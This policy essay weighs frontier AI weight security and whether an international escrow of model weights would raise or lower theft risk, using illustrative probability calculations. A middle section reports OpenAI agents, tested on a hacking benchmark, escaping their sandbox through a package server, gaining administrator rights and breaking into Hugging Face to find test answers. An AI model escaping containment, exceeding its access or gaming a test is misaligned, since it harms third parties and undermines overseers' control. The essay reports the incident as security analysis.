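A critical essay, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes the list of attackers in Anthropic's policy. The ASL-3 standard was meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known methods. It excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. By implication, it also excluded a state that targeted Anthropic specifically and developed new methods to do so. The standard corresponds roughly to RAND's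 SL3.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which announced the change, cited RAND's view that the highest level of protection was not yet achievable. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the ASL-3 measures still apply to Anthropic's models and must now cover insider threats. The industry recommendations go further, naming RAND's SL4 and including protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive.

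Anthropic also publishes a list of security goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that these are targets, and that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company. One goal was to start "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented security. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had started them, but this doesn't yet make the weights harder to steal.

Anthropic's policy ties its safeguards to four kinds of threat, which do not include hacking, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's report of that name. No threshold in the policy requires stronger protection for weights when a model gets better at hacking, although an intelligence service would especially value that skill. Hacking ability still drove many of the changes in the August report, including some in its appendix on weight security.

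Most of the other developers say less about the attackers they expect. The table gives the year of each framework because companies revise them often.

| Developer | Commitment on weight security | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | ASL-3 measures for its models | Non-state attackers and insiders, and states only if their attacks are untargeted |
| OpenAI (2025) | Stronger controls for models it rates "High" in dangerous capability | No class of attacker |
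| Google DeepMind (2025) | SL2 for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research | Those that match RAND's levels |
| Meta (2025) | Restricted access and protection from hacking for models it rates high-risk | No class of attacker |
| xAI (2025) | Security sufficient to prevent theft | Motivated non-state attackers |

None of these commitments reaches SL5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a common minimum for most of the companies. It asks developers to specify which attackers they defend against, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

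Outsiders have publicly checked very little of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for external review of the company's regular Risk Reports. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of Anthropic's board, has also been able to request such a review. A reviewer can test a report's reasoning by reading it, but testing the defences would take a hired team of attackers. No developer appears to have published the results of an independent attempt to steal its weights. Detailed results would help real thieves, but stating only who tested the defences and whether they got through would reveal much less.

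### The level they have probably reached

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. This was her own assessment, since companies do not publish their levels. Her estimate fits Anthropic's description of ASL-3 from the same month and the study reported by TIME, which found no AI company secure against state-level theft.

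Security should have improved in the eighteen months since then. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that the best-protected developers are at SL3, with some SL4 measures. Such a developer should be able to stop most criminals and lone insiders, but probably not a leading state that made stealing its weights a top priority.

### Copies outside the developers

Developers already share custody of their weights with cloud companies. Anthropic serves Claude from Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, and OpenAI also uses other companies' clouds. The critical essay on Anthropic's commitments argues that this leaves a gap in Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, because the three cloud companies could field such teams and their own staff maintain the machines that hold the weights.

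When encryption and access rules work, they can stop a technician who can touch a server from reading what is on it, but chips now on sale offer little protection against someone who can open the server. Anthropic therefore has to trust its cloud partners' guards and vetting. A beneficiary state would have to trust a custodian in much the same way, except that cloud companies already have large security departments and long experience.

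A popular model also exists in many readable copies. If a developer serves it from 100,000 accelerators in groups of 64, the recommended minimum for Kimi K3, it holds about 1,560 copies in working memory at once. The number of separate sites and organisations matters more to a thief than the number of copies, because copies at one site usually share the same defences. Some copies may be outside data centres. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart mentioned that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops.

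At least one frontier model has also gone to a government site. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. *The classified frontier*, a newsletter article, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived that May with armed security officers, carrying the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, in locked metal briefcases. Venado runs on a classified network with no link to the outside, so someone had to carry the weights in.

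This delivery is much like the first step of an escrow. It suggests that a developer will let a copy leave its premises if it trusts the recipient, and that moving the files is not a serious obstacle. But the recipient was a laboratory of OpenAI's own government, with cleared staff and decades of experience in guarding secrets. The laboratory also received o3 for immediate use, so the weights had to be readable on a working machine. A developer would need to place more trust in an international custodian, though the custodian could leave the files encrypted.

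Most outside testers do not seem to receive weights. They send requests to the model on machines that the developer controls, sometimes with the outer safeguards turned off. This gives an intruder more accounts to steal, but no additional copies of the weights.

### OpenAI's containment failure in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to turn software flaws into working attacks. The models ran as agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes security inside a leading developer in unusual detail.

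The agents' main way out was Artifactory, a server that supplied them with approved software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, a team saw some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
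| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again through the rebuilt server | Hacking tests had resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a group of research machines | An alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack |

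OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. By 27 June, responders had worked out that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how important this was, even after the break-in of early July. Someone trying to steal weights might trigger similar alerts, and staff who are used to strange behaviour from their own models could easily dismiss them.

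The agents had been able to reach the internet for eleven days when the alert came on 19 July. At ten megabits per second, sending out the 1.05-terabyte Mistral model would take less than ten days. The incident does not show that the agents could have stolen a model, because their improvised routes may have been too slow and they were looking for test answers. They did send a signing key for the package server to an outside site, but this needed hardly any bandwidth.

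OpenAI reports that on 19 July, the agents attacking its systems obtained access tokens for the service that stores the company's secrets and for the one that controls who may use which systems. A human thief would want both, but OpenAI does not mention weights in its account, so it is unclear whether the tokens would have given access to any stored weights. That day the agents also found keys and forging code that earlier agents had left in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. They used these to become administrators again, two weeks after the first break-in was discovered.

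The clean-up offers rare evidence of how OpenAI stored research weights. By 23 July the company had locked down the weights of the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still running. It then moved the versions it knew of into restricted storage, deleted copies from their original locations and began changing the keys. These were research prototypes, and OpenAI may keep better track of its commercial models. Still, SL3 calls for weights to be kept in a few closely managed places, and OpenAI's first lockdown missed a version.

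The incident is limited evidence about outside theft because the agents started inside OpenAI's network, with working computers and the usual safeguards off, while an outside thief would first have to get in. The research network is also separate from the systems that serve customers, and OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. But a bribed employee or malicious code in a software update would also start inside, so the incident is better evidence about insiders and suppliers than about remote attacks.

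Anthropic had simpler security lapses. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, which draws on reporting by *Fortune*, reports that the existence of Mythos first became known because details of it were in a publicly accessible database. Anthropic later accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours. If the files had been weights on a fast server, three hours would have been enough to copy the Mistral model over a gigabit connection.

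### Fixes announced and fixes tested

OpenAI quickly removed the package server from the research environment and required every job there to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is harder to escape from. When the August report came out, the company was still narrowing outbound connections across its research networks, installing more sensors and building a tool to halt tests everywhere at once. These measures are mainly meant to contain AI agents, but they also help protect weights, since a thief inside the network would need many of the same routes out.

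OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of what models write while they reason. It aims to notify staff within thirty minutes of suspicious activity, and claims the new system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made that calculation itself, in hindsight. The alert of 27 June shows that an alarm achieves little if the people on call decide to carry on.

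OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate the investigation's main findings and suggest improvements, while two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how the models had behaved. None of this work tested the finished defences by attacking them. OpenAI's own safety committees reviewed the repairs, but no outsider appears to have published a test of them. Until someone does, the repairs are a weak reason to credit OpenAI with a higher security level than before.

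Faults in a developer's safeguards can also go unnoticed for a long time. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, which filter for dangerous requests, had a gap that lasted eleven months. This classifier did not protect weights, but a fault in an access rule could go unnoticed in the same way.

### The record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment backed by about thirty governments, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The report focuses on the most capable systems. Weights of less capable models have leaked, and two of those leaks came from people to whom the developer had given a copy.

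In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2024 a version of an unreleased Mistral AI model appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it and the copy carried a watermark. Both cases resemble the handover form of escrow, although neither involved a custodian bound by strict rules, and Mistral's model was already old.

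Thieves have since taken more interest in companies' own models. A Google report on threats from the second quarter of 2026 described a rise in such thefts, according to ITmedia. Intruders stole drug research, AI research data and in-house AI models from a healthcare organisation, then threatened to publish the data unless it paid. Another group stole source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI. Neither victim was a frontier developer.

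The clearest later case was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October 2026, and on 24 October intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted the machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that for some accounts the first intrusion affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, describes the incomplete models as weights.

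Fireworks linked the first attack to a known criminal group, and the attackers seem mainly to have wanted to resell access to AI models at their victims' expense. Nobody has reported that they took a frontier developer's weights. The second intrusion is the more useful warning for a custodian, because the attackers got in through a company that Fireworks relied on for machines.

Members of a forum on the chat service Discord also gained unauthorised access to Mythos itself and kept using it, apparently not for attacks, according to Value the Markets. They could send the model requests, which is easier than obtaining a copy of its weights. One security expert told *Fortune* that if a random forum could get in, China already had, but this is a guess and concerns access to the service, not the weights.

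Recent American accusations against China also concern copying models by using them. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. None of the report's five main findings is about stolen weights, but the report also has a classified annex, so its public findings may not cover everything the committee knows.

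### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

A theft of frontier weights becomes public only if someone detects and discloses it. RAND's experts believed that most state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a state that stole a model would have good reason to use it secretly. Google found most of Linwei Ding's copying only after an outsider's tip. OpenAI investigated strange activity on its own network for weeks before it understood what its agents had done.

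In its first statement on the July incident, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was accurate for the alert of 19 July, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days earlier, had already described an attack by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI connected the activity to that attack after Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed it. In a weight theft the victim is the developer itself, so there may be no other company to alert it.

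Developers can also choose not to disclose a breach. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. The company told its staff that April but not the public, who learned of it from *The New York Times* in July 2024. When a company does disclose a breach, its early statements can still be wrong. Fireworks at first found no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, and corrected this about a month later.

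The law does not close this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's stricter code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach to regulators, but the regulators need not publish the report. At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked the leading American developers for records of attempted thefts, but no reply appears to be public.

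How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on the thief. Suppose someone starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that a state has stolen frontier weights, and that such a theft would have a 20 per cent chance of becoming public. Hearing of no theft should then lower the estimate only slightly:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44, or 44 per cent.

Criminals who want a ransom or a buyer are much more likely than states to reveal a theft. If a criminal theft had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public, the same calculation would lower the estimated probability that one has happened from 50 to 9 per cent. The 50 and 90 per cent figures are illustrative, but the lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that no gang has stolen a frontier model and very little evidence that no state has.

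## Whether escrow raises the total risk of theft

Depositing a model adds a copy of its weights and removes none, because the developer keeps running the model itself. If nothing else changed, escrow could only raise the risk of theft. To lower the total risk, escrow would have to make developers guard their own copies better, give states less reason to steal, or replace riskier copies that states would otherwise hold, and these effects would have to outweigh the risk from the added copy.

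### Four developers and one escrow

Let *p* be the chance that someone steals a model from its developer in a given year, and *e* the chance that someone steals it from the escrow. If the two events are independent, the chance of at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − e).

Suppose *p* is 0.10 and *e* is 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, because the public record of thefts is too sparse to estimate *p*, and no weight depository exists from which to estimate *e*. The yearly risk to one model is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without escrow.

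Now suppose four developers each deposit one model, and a thief who gets into the escrow takes all four.

| Yearly risk at the escrow | Chance of at least one theft | Expected number of stolen models | Chance of losing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escrow | 34% | 0.40 | 0.01% |
| 1.3% | 35% | 0.45 | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.58 | 5% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.76 | 10% |
| 15% | 44% | 0.94 | 15% |

The 1.3 per cent row adds the earlier illustrative estimates for an offline deposit, 0.3 per cent from storage and 1 per cent from tests. Both cover the deposit's whole life, so they are probably too high for a single year.

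At an escrow risk of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one theft rises by only about three percentage points, because weaknesses at the four developers already account for most of that chance. The chance of losing all four models rises about 500-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20. Losing all four is less than four times as bad as losing one, because a thief who had the best model would gain less from the others. But the models may have different dangerous skills, and all four developers would lose exclusive control of their main products at once.

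### How much safer developers would have to become

Suppose the escrow agreement makes developers improve their security, so that the risk of theft from each one falls from *p* to *p′*. A model is safer than before if

(1 − p′)(1 − e) > 1 − p,

which rearranges to

p′ < (p − e) / (1 − e).

With the same numbers, *p′* has to be below 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3 per cent, so each developer would have to cut its risk nearly in half to make up for the escrow. If the escrow's risk is only 1.3 per cent, a cut from 10 to 8.8 per cent is enough. If *e* equals *p*, the developer would have to cut its own risk to zero to break even. If *e* exceeds *p*, no improvement is enough, because the escrow alone is riskier than the developer used to be.

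Someone who cares only about whether any frontier model is stolen could accept a smaller improvement in each developer's security. Because all four developers improve and there is only one escrow, each developer's risk needs to fall only to about 8.8 per cent to bring the chance of at least one theft back to 34 per cent. The chance of losing all four models can't fall below the escrow's own 5 per cent, however secure the developers become. A developer deciding whether to make a deposit will probably look at the risk to its own model, so 5.3 per cent is the most relevant figure.

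Escrow deserves credit only for improvements it causes. If a developer would have cut its risk of theft to 5.3 per cent without escrow, depositing its weights raises that risk back to 10 per cent.

### Weaknesses in common

Developers and custodians buy chips, network equipment and software from many of the same companies, so their failures would not be fully independent. Suppose a flaw in shared equipment gives a thief a 3 per cent chance each year of stealing from all four developers and the escrow at once. Suppose also that the total risk is still 10 per cent for each developer and 5 per cent for the escrow, and that the rest of each risk is independent.

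The chance of losing all four models is then 3 per cent without escrow and 5 per cent with it. Escrow also raises the chance of at least one theft from 28 to 30 per cent. The first calculation gave a 500-fold increase because it assumed that developers never fail together, which made losing all four models from separate sites seem almost impossible.

For a single model, escrow adds less risk when thefts from the escrow and the developer tend to happen in the same years. The total risk would stay at 10 per cent if the escrow were robbed only in years when the developer was too, and would rise to 15 per cent if the two thefts never happened in the same year. A custodian still has reason to use different equipment from the developer's, because this could keep a flaw at the developer from exposing the escrow too, and so lower *e*.

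### Where attackers would put their effort

A fixed value for *e* also doesn't account for attackers choosing their targets. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how Chinese attackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and the attackers went after some of the less secure ones.

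If a thief wants one model and can try only one place, he will choose the one with the weakest security. An escrow that is better guarded than the developer then adds no risk, because he will rob the developer as before. A criminal group may be in this position, but a leading state can run many operations at once and try both.

A thief who wants several models has a reason to concentrate on the escrow. Suppose attackers move some of their effort there, so that the risk at each of the four developers falls from 10 to 8 per cent and the escrow's rises from 5 to 12 per cent. The chance of at least one theft falls slightly, to 37 per cent, but the expected number of stolen models rises from 0.58 to 0.76, and the chance of losing all four rises to 12 per cent. Even if the developers' own security were then perfect, each model would be more likely to be stolen than if there were no escrow, because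 the escrow's 12 per cent risk exceeds the original 10 per cent risk at a developer.

### A richer target with more parties

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the related case of merging the West's leading AI projects into one. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money for defence and closer access to the American government's expertise. But it might attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate ones put together. Forethought concludes that the net effect on theft is unclear.

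The case for merging is weaker for escrow, because a merger closes the separate projects and leaves attackers fewer places to try, while an escrow keeps every developer's systems running and adds its own. The concentration argument described earlier still applies. But a custodian that only stores weights needs few people and little software, so Forethought's worry about size matters much less.

Forethought also expects a merger to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to overcome better defences and would have a stronger motive to try. Escrow could likewise lower the risk of theft by criminals but raise the risk of theft by a state. Suppose criminals have a 5 per cent chance of robbing a developer and a 0.5 per cent chance of robbing the escrow. The developer then needs to cut its own risk only to 4.5 per cent to keep the total from rising. But if a leading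 state has a 5 per cent chance of robbing the developer and a 6 per cent chance of robbing the escrow, no cut by the developer is enough.

Belfield shares Forethought's concern that adding countries makes security harder. He ranks a national project as the most secure, an allied project second and private companies last. He also points out that Klaus Fuchs was one of many people who passed atomic secrets to Moscow. Several of the others were American, so excluding allies would not have protected the secrets.

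Belfield's ranking weakly suggests that a custodian run by allies might be safer than a company. But he compares projects that would replace one another. If the companies keep their copies, each model could be stolen from either the company or the escrow, even if the escrow is safer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a central American project to build superintelligence would alarm rivals and invite espionage, sabotage or even a military strike. It suggests that states distinguish such projects from data centres that only run consumer services. A custodian that stores models already in use and trains nothing should look less threatening, so rivals would have less reason to sabotage it but just as much reason to steal from it, because the weights would be useful to them whether or not the custodian was a threat.

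### Whether assured states would steal or build less

The argument that access reduces dangerous behaviour by states predates the June 2026 cutoff. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international body that could offer access to safe technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes sharing AI resources as a way to attract states behind the frontier. ICT4Peace (2026) claims that a binding agreement on extreme risks will win broad support only if it includes access. In return for escrow, beneficiary states could promise not to steal weights and to report attempts by others.

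This bargain could reduce only the risk of theft that comes from beneficiary states. If those states accounted for a tenth of the risk at each developer and escrow removed their motive completely, a risk of 10 per cent would fall to 9 per cent, still well above the 5.3 per cent needed to break even. They would have to account for nearly half of the risk for removing their motive to offset the risk that escrow adds. The states with the strongest motive, such as China, are likely to be outside the scheme.

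Forethought addresses this problem by offering benefits to outsiders as well. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, though not the weights, along with a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. An escrow could similarly guarantee outsiders the use of a model without any right to a release, but a rival planning military or intelligence uses might not trust a service that others can monitor and switch off.

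States assured of access might also be less inclined to train their own frontier models, which would leave fewer developers to steal from. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, gives the case for such programmes: if frontier AI is essential and American access is unreliable, a country needs its own, whatever the cost. He criticises this conclusion but thinks the evidence for its premises is growing. The Asset's *Access not ownership key to AI sovereignty outside US* argues instead that a state needs reliable access to frontier models, wherever they come from. If so, a trustworthy escrow could remove much of the motive for national programmes.

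But states have other reasons to build. Uppsala University (2026) argues that a multinational partnership would give its members influence over how models are developed and controlled, which a guarantee of access can't do. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts an American policy of offering different countries different versions of the same model. Escrow offers little protection against this, because the release conditions might never apply to a state that received a weaker version but was never cut off. To cover this case, the agreement would have to count a downgrade as a partial cutoff and require the developer to deposit the full version.

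It is also uncertain how much theft cancelling a national programme would prevent. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* describes a state-backed attempt to catch up with America's frontier models as doomed, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion. A programme that never reaches the frontier produces no frontier weights to steal, although its managers might be tempted to steal weights from another developer.

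If the programme instead succeeds and becomes a fifth developer with a yearly risk of 10 per cent, the chance that thieves get at least one frontier model rises from 34 to 41 per cent. With four developers and an escrow, the chance is 38 per cent, so on this measure an escrow that prevented one successful new programme would lower the risk. But the expected number of stolen models would still be higher with four developers and the escrow, at 0.58, than with five developers and no escrow, at 0.50.

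*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that good security gives countries more reason to race to build advanced AI, because winning is worth less if rivals can easily steal the winner's weights. The essay presents this effect as plausible but does not claim it is likely. Escrow would have little influence on the motive to race, in either direction, as long as rivals could still try to steal weights from developers.

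### Replacing national copies

Escrow looks much better if beneficiary states would otherwise obtain copies of their own. Suppose three states would each hold a national copy with a 10 per cent yearly risk of theft. With the developer's copy, that makes four targets, and the yearly risk that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. If all three states accept one escrow instead, the risk falls to 14.5 per cent.

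| What states would hold without escrow | Risk to the model without escrow | Risk with escrow instead |
|---|---|---|
| No copy | 10% | 14.5% |
| One national copy with a 10% risk | 19% | 14.5% |
| Three national copies with a 10% risk each | 34% | 14.5% |
| Three national copies with a 1% risk each | 13% | 14.5% |

Nobody can be sure in advance that the states would get their copies. On these numbers, if escrow always prevents such copies, it lowers the average risk when there is more than about an 18 per cent chance that three would exist without it. If escrow prevents them only half the time, the chance has to be above 35 per cent. If the states keep their national copies and also join the escrow, the risk rises from 34 to 38 per cent.

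There is some evidence of demand for national copies. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that customers are asking AI companies to place frontier models on infrastructure the customers control, including sovereign clouds, which keep data and equipment under one country's law. The article covers a product from OPAQUE, which sells protection for such deployments, so the claim of demand may not be impartial. The article also doesn't show that any government has received the weights of a leading closed model.

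OPAQUE's standard would make national copies harder to steal. It uses attestation to withhold the key until the customer's machines meet conditions set by the developer. The company says it tested this on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public test suite uses made-up evidence and skips the cryptographic checks on AI chips. Help Net Security notes that the standard also doesn't solve the problem of extracted hardware keys.

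Three national copies are as safe as one escrow with a 5 per cent risk of theft if each copy has a risk of about 1.7 per cent. Hardware locks might reduce the risk to that level, but the developer can also use them to withdraw access later, and a government that ordered a cutoff could order the developer to do so. Locked copies would suit a state worried about its data, but would not give it the protection against a cutoff that escrow is supposed to provide.

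### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Gomes (2026) makes a broader version of the substitution argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes argues that restricting access to AI without providing a supervised alternative may push users to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unauthorised tools, where nobody can monitor them. A supervised alternative would keep more users where auditors can see what they do, although people who want to avoid oversight would still leave.

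Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These examples show that people get round restrictions on chips and services, but not that governments denied a model become more likely to steal its weights. Stealing weights requires far more skill than smuggling chips or using a prohibited AI tool.

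Escrow also only partly addresses the displacement that Gomes describes. A sealed deposit gives nobody access to a model in ordinary times, so it doesn't help users who are already excluded or can't afford the service. It could discourage states from making risky preparations for a future cutoff, such as seeking their own copies. To affect everyday use, the custodian would have to run a continuous service, which would leave the weights more exposed to theft.

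### Replacing an open release

Escrow reduces the spread of weights that a developer would otherwise publish. An open release makes the weights available to everyone, while the model with escrow has a 14.5 per cent yearly risk of theft. In general, escrow with a 5 per cent yearly risk of theft is worthwhile for limiting spread if it prevents an open release that had more than a 5 per cent chance of happening that year.

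The comparison is too simple because it treats every way of losing control of the weights as equally bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen closed weights pose risks similar to those of open weights, but potentially without any of the mitigations. An open release also lets defenders use the model immediately, whereas a thief may keep a stolen copy secret.

Escrow is unlikely to replace many open releases. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* points out that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese developers and that openness became explicit Chinese policy in July 2026. A Western escrow gives those developers no reason to stop releasing weights. In the United States, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies release open models on a predictable schedule after independent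 risk tests, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. The leading companies would presumably publish models safer or less capable than those a state would want in escrow.

The two approaches could be used one after the other. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a joint international project might publish a model's weights once the risks are low enough, perhaps after better models have surpassed it. A custodian could likewise publish deposits that pass the tests described earlier, which would leave it with fewer files to guard.

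### Whether escrow would pay for better security

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), citing RAND, notes that developers may need government help to stop determined states from stealing weights. If beneficiary states helped pay for an escrow and warned it of planned attacks, they could also give the depositors some of the same help.

Money alone would probably make little difference to a developer's security. The storage-only custodian costed earlier would spend about €23 million a year on staff, a tiny fraction of what the leading developers have raised. Contributions on that scale would also have to pay for the escrow's guards first.

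A common obligation would be more useful. Belfield notes that the strictest measures would make hiring harder and slow down research, so companies are unlikely to adopt them alone. An escrow agreement could require every depositor to protect its own copies to the same level within a fixed time, so that no company would fall behind the others by complying. This could plausibly get below the 5.3 per cent break-even, because the requirement would cover the copies that carry most of the original risk.

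However, a government can impose the same requirement without creating an escrow. Forethought makes this point about mergers, arguing that the American government could provide strong security to several separate projects or order them to achieve it. That would improve developers' security without creating an extra copy of the weights. The improvement counts as a benefit of escrow only if governments would not act otherwise, for example because Washington agrees to stricter rules as part of a deal in which allies get their deposits and help with intelligence.

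Gekker and colleagues suggest another possible benefit. The secure weight modules they propose could let states verify each other's promises about how they use a model. If developers used the same hardware for their own copies, an escrow's purchases might help pay for the hardware's development. The modules are still years away, so this can't offset the risk of an escrow created now.

### Release as planned proliferation

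A state that receives weights under the agreed conditions has not stolen them. But a developer's home government may still see a handover as planned proliferation, because it gives other governments permanent copies that the developer can't control. Each copy also adds a risk of theft, even if the government holding it can be trusted.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a cutoff that triggers a handover to ten states. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one of ten copies leaks was about 40 per cent, so the possibility of a handover adds a risk of about 4 per cent a year. This raises the escrow's total risk from 5 to 8.8 per cent and brings the overall risk to the model to 18 per cent. To break even, the developer would have to cut its own risk from 10 to 1.3 per cent.

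A handover is also hard to reverse because verifying that weights have been deleted is an unsolved problem, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The paper focuses mainly on developers, who could extract weights from their own secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. A beneficiary that owns the machines running a released model would have the same advantage.

Deletion would matter most if someone later discovered that a model was much more dangerous than its testers believed. Governments might then want to ensure that nobody runs it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights in a small number of physical locations so that inspectors can monitor every use. A sealed deposit adds one location with no running machines, which is fairly easy to monitor. Handing the weights to ten states would make monitoring far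 harder, because each state could move them again.

Supporters of escrow can reply that a release would be rare and that the beneficiaries are friendly states with secure sites. Both points reduce the risk of theft, but handing over the weights would still be irreversible. A better reply is that the custodian can run the model itself and stop when the cutoff ends. The opponents' objection to release therefore applies mainly to handovers.

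### Conditions for a lower risk

Escrow raises the risk of theft if beneficiary states would otherwise rely on ordinary access and open models, and if developers protect their own copies no better than before. The increase for each model is then *e*(1 − *p*), or 4.5 percentage points on the illustrative numbers. This case is probably closest to the situation in late 2026, because there is evidence that customers want national copies of closed models but little evidence that foreign governments are getting them.

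Escrow lowers the total risk of theft if it replaces a national copy that is easier to steal than the escrowed one, or if it leads developers to reduce their own risk by enough to offset the risk the escrowed copy adds. Smaller effects of both kinds can also lower the total in combination. Suppose the developer's copy has a 10 per cent risk of theft, and there is a 10 per cent chance that three states would each get a copy with the same risk. Without escrow, the average risk to the model is about 12.4 per cent. If escrow prevents the national copies and leads the developer to cut its own risk to 8 per cent, a custodian with a 5 per cent risk brings the total to 12.6 per cent, almost the same as without escrow. Escrow would lower the total if the custodian's risk were slightly below 5 per cent.

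The agreement could require beneficiary states to give up any claim to national copies, but states would have to sign it before they received any. A state that already has a copy can promise to delete the weights in return for joining the escrow, but nobody can verify that it has.
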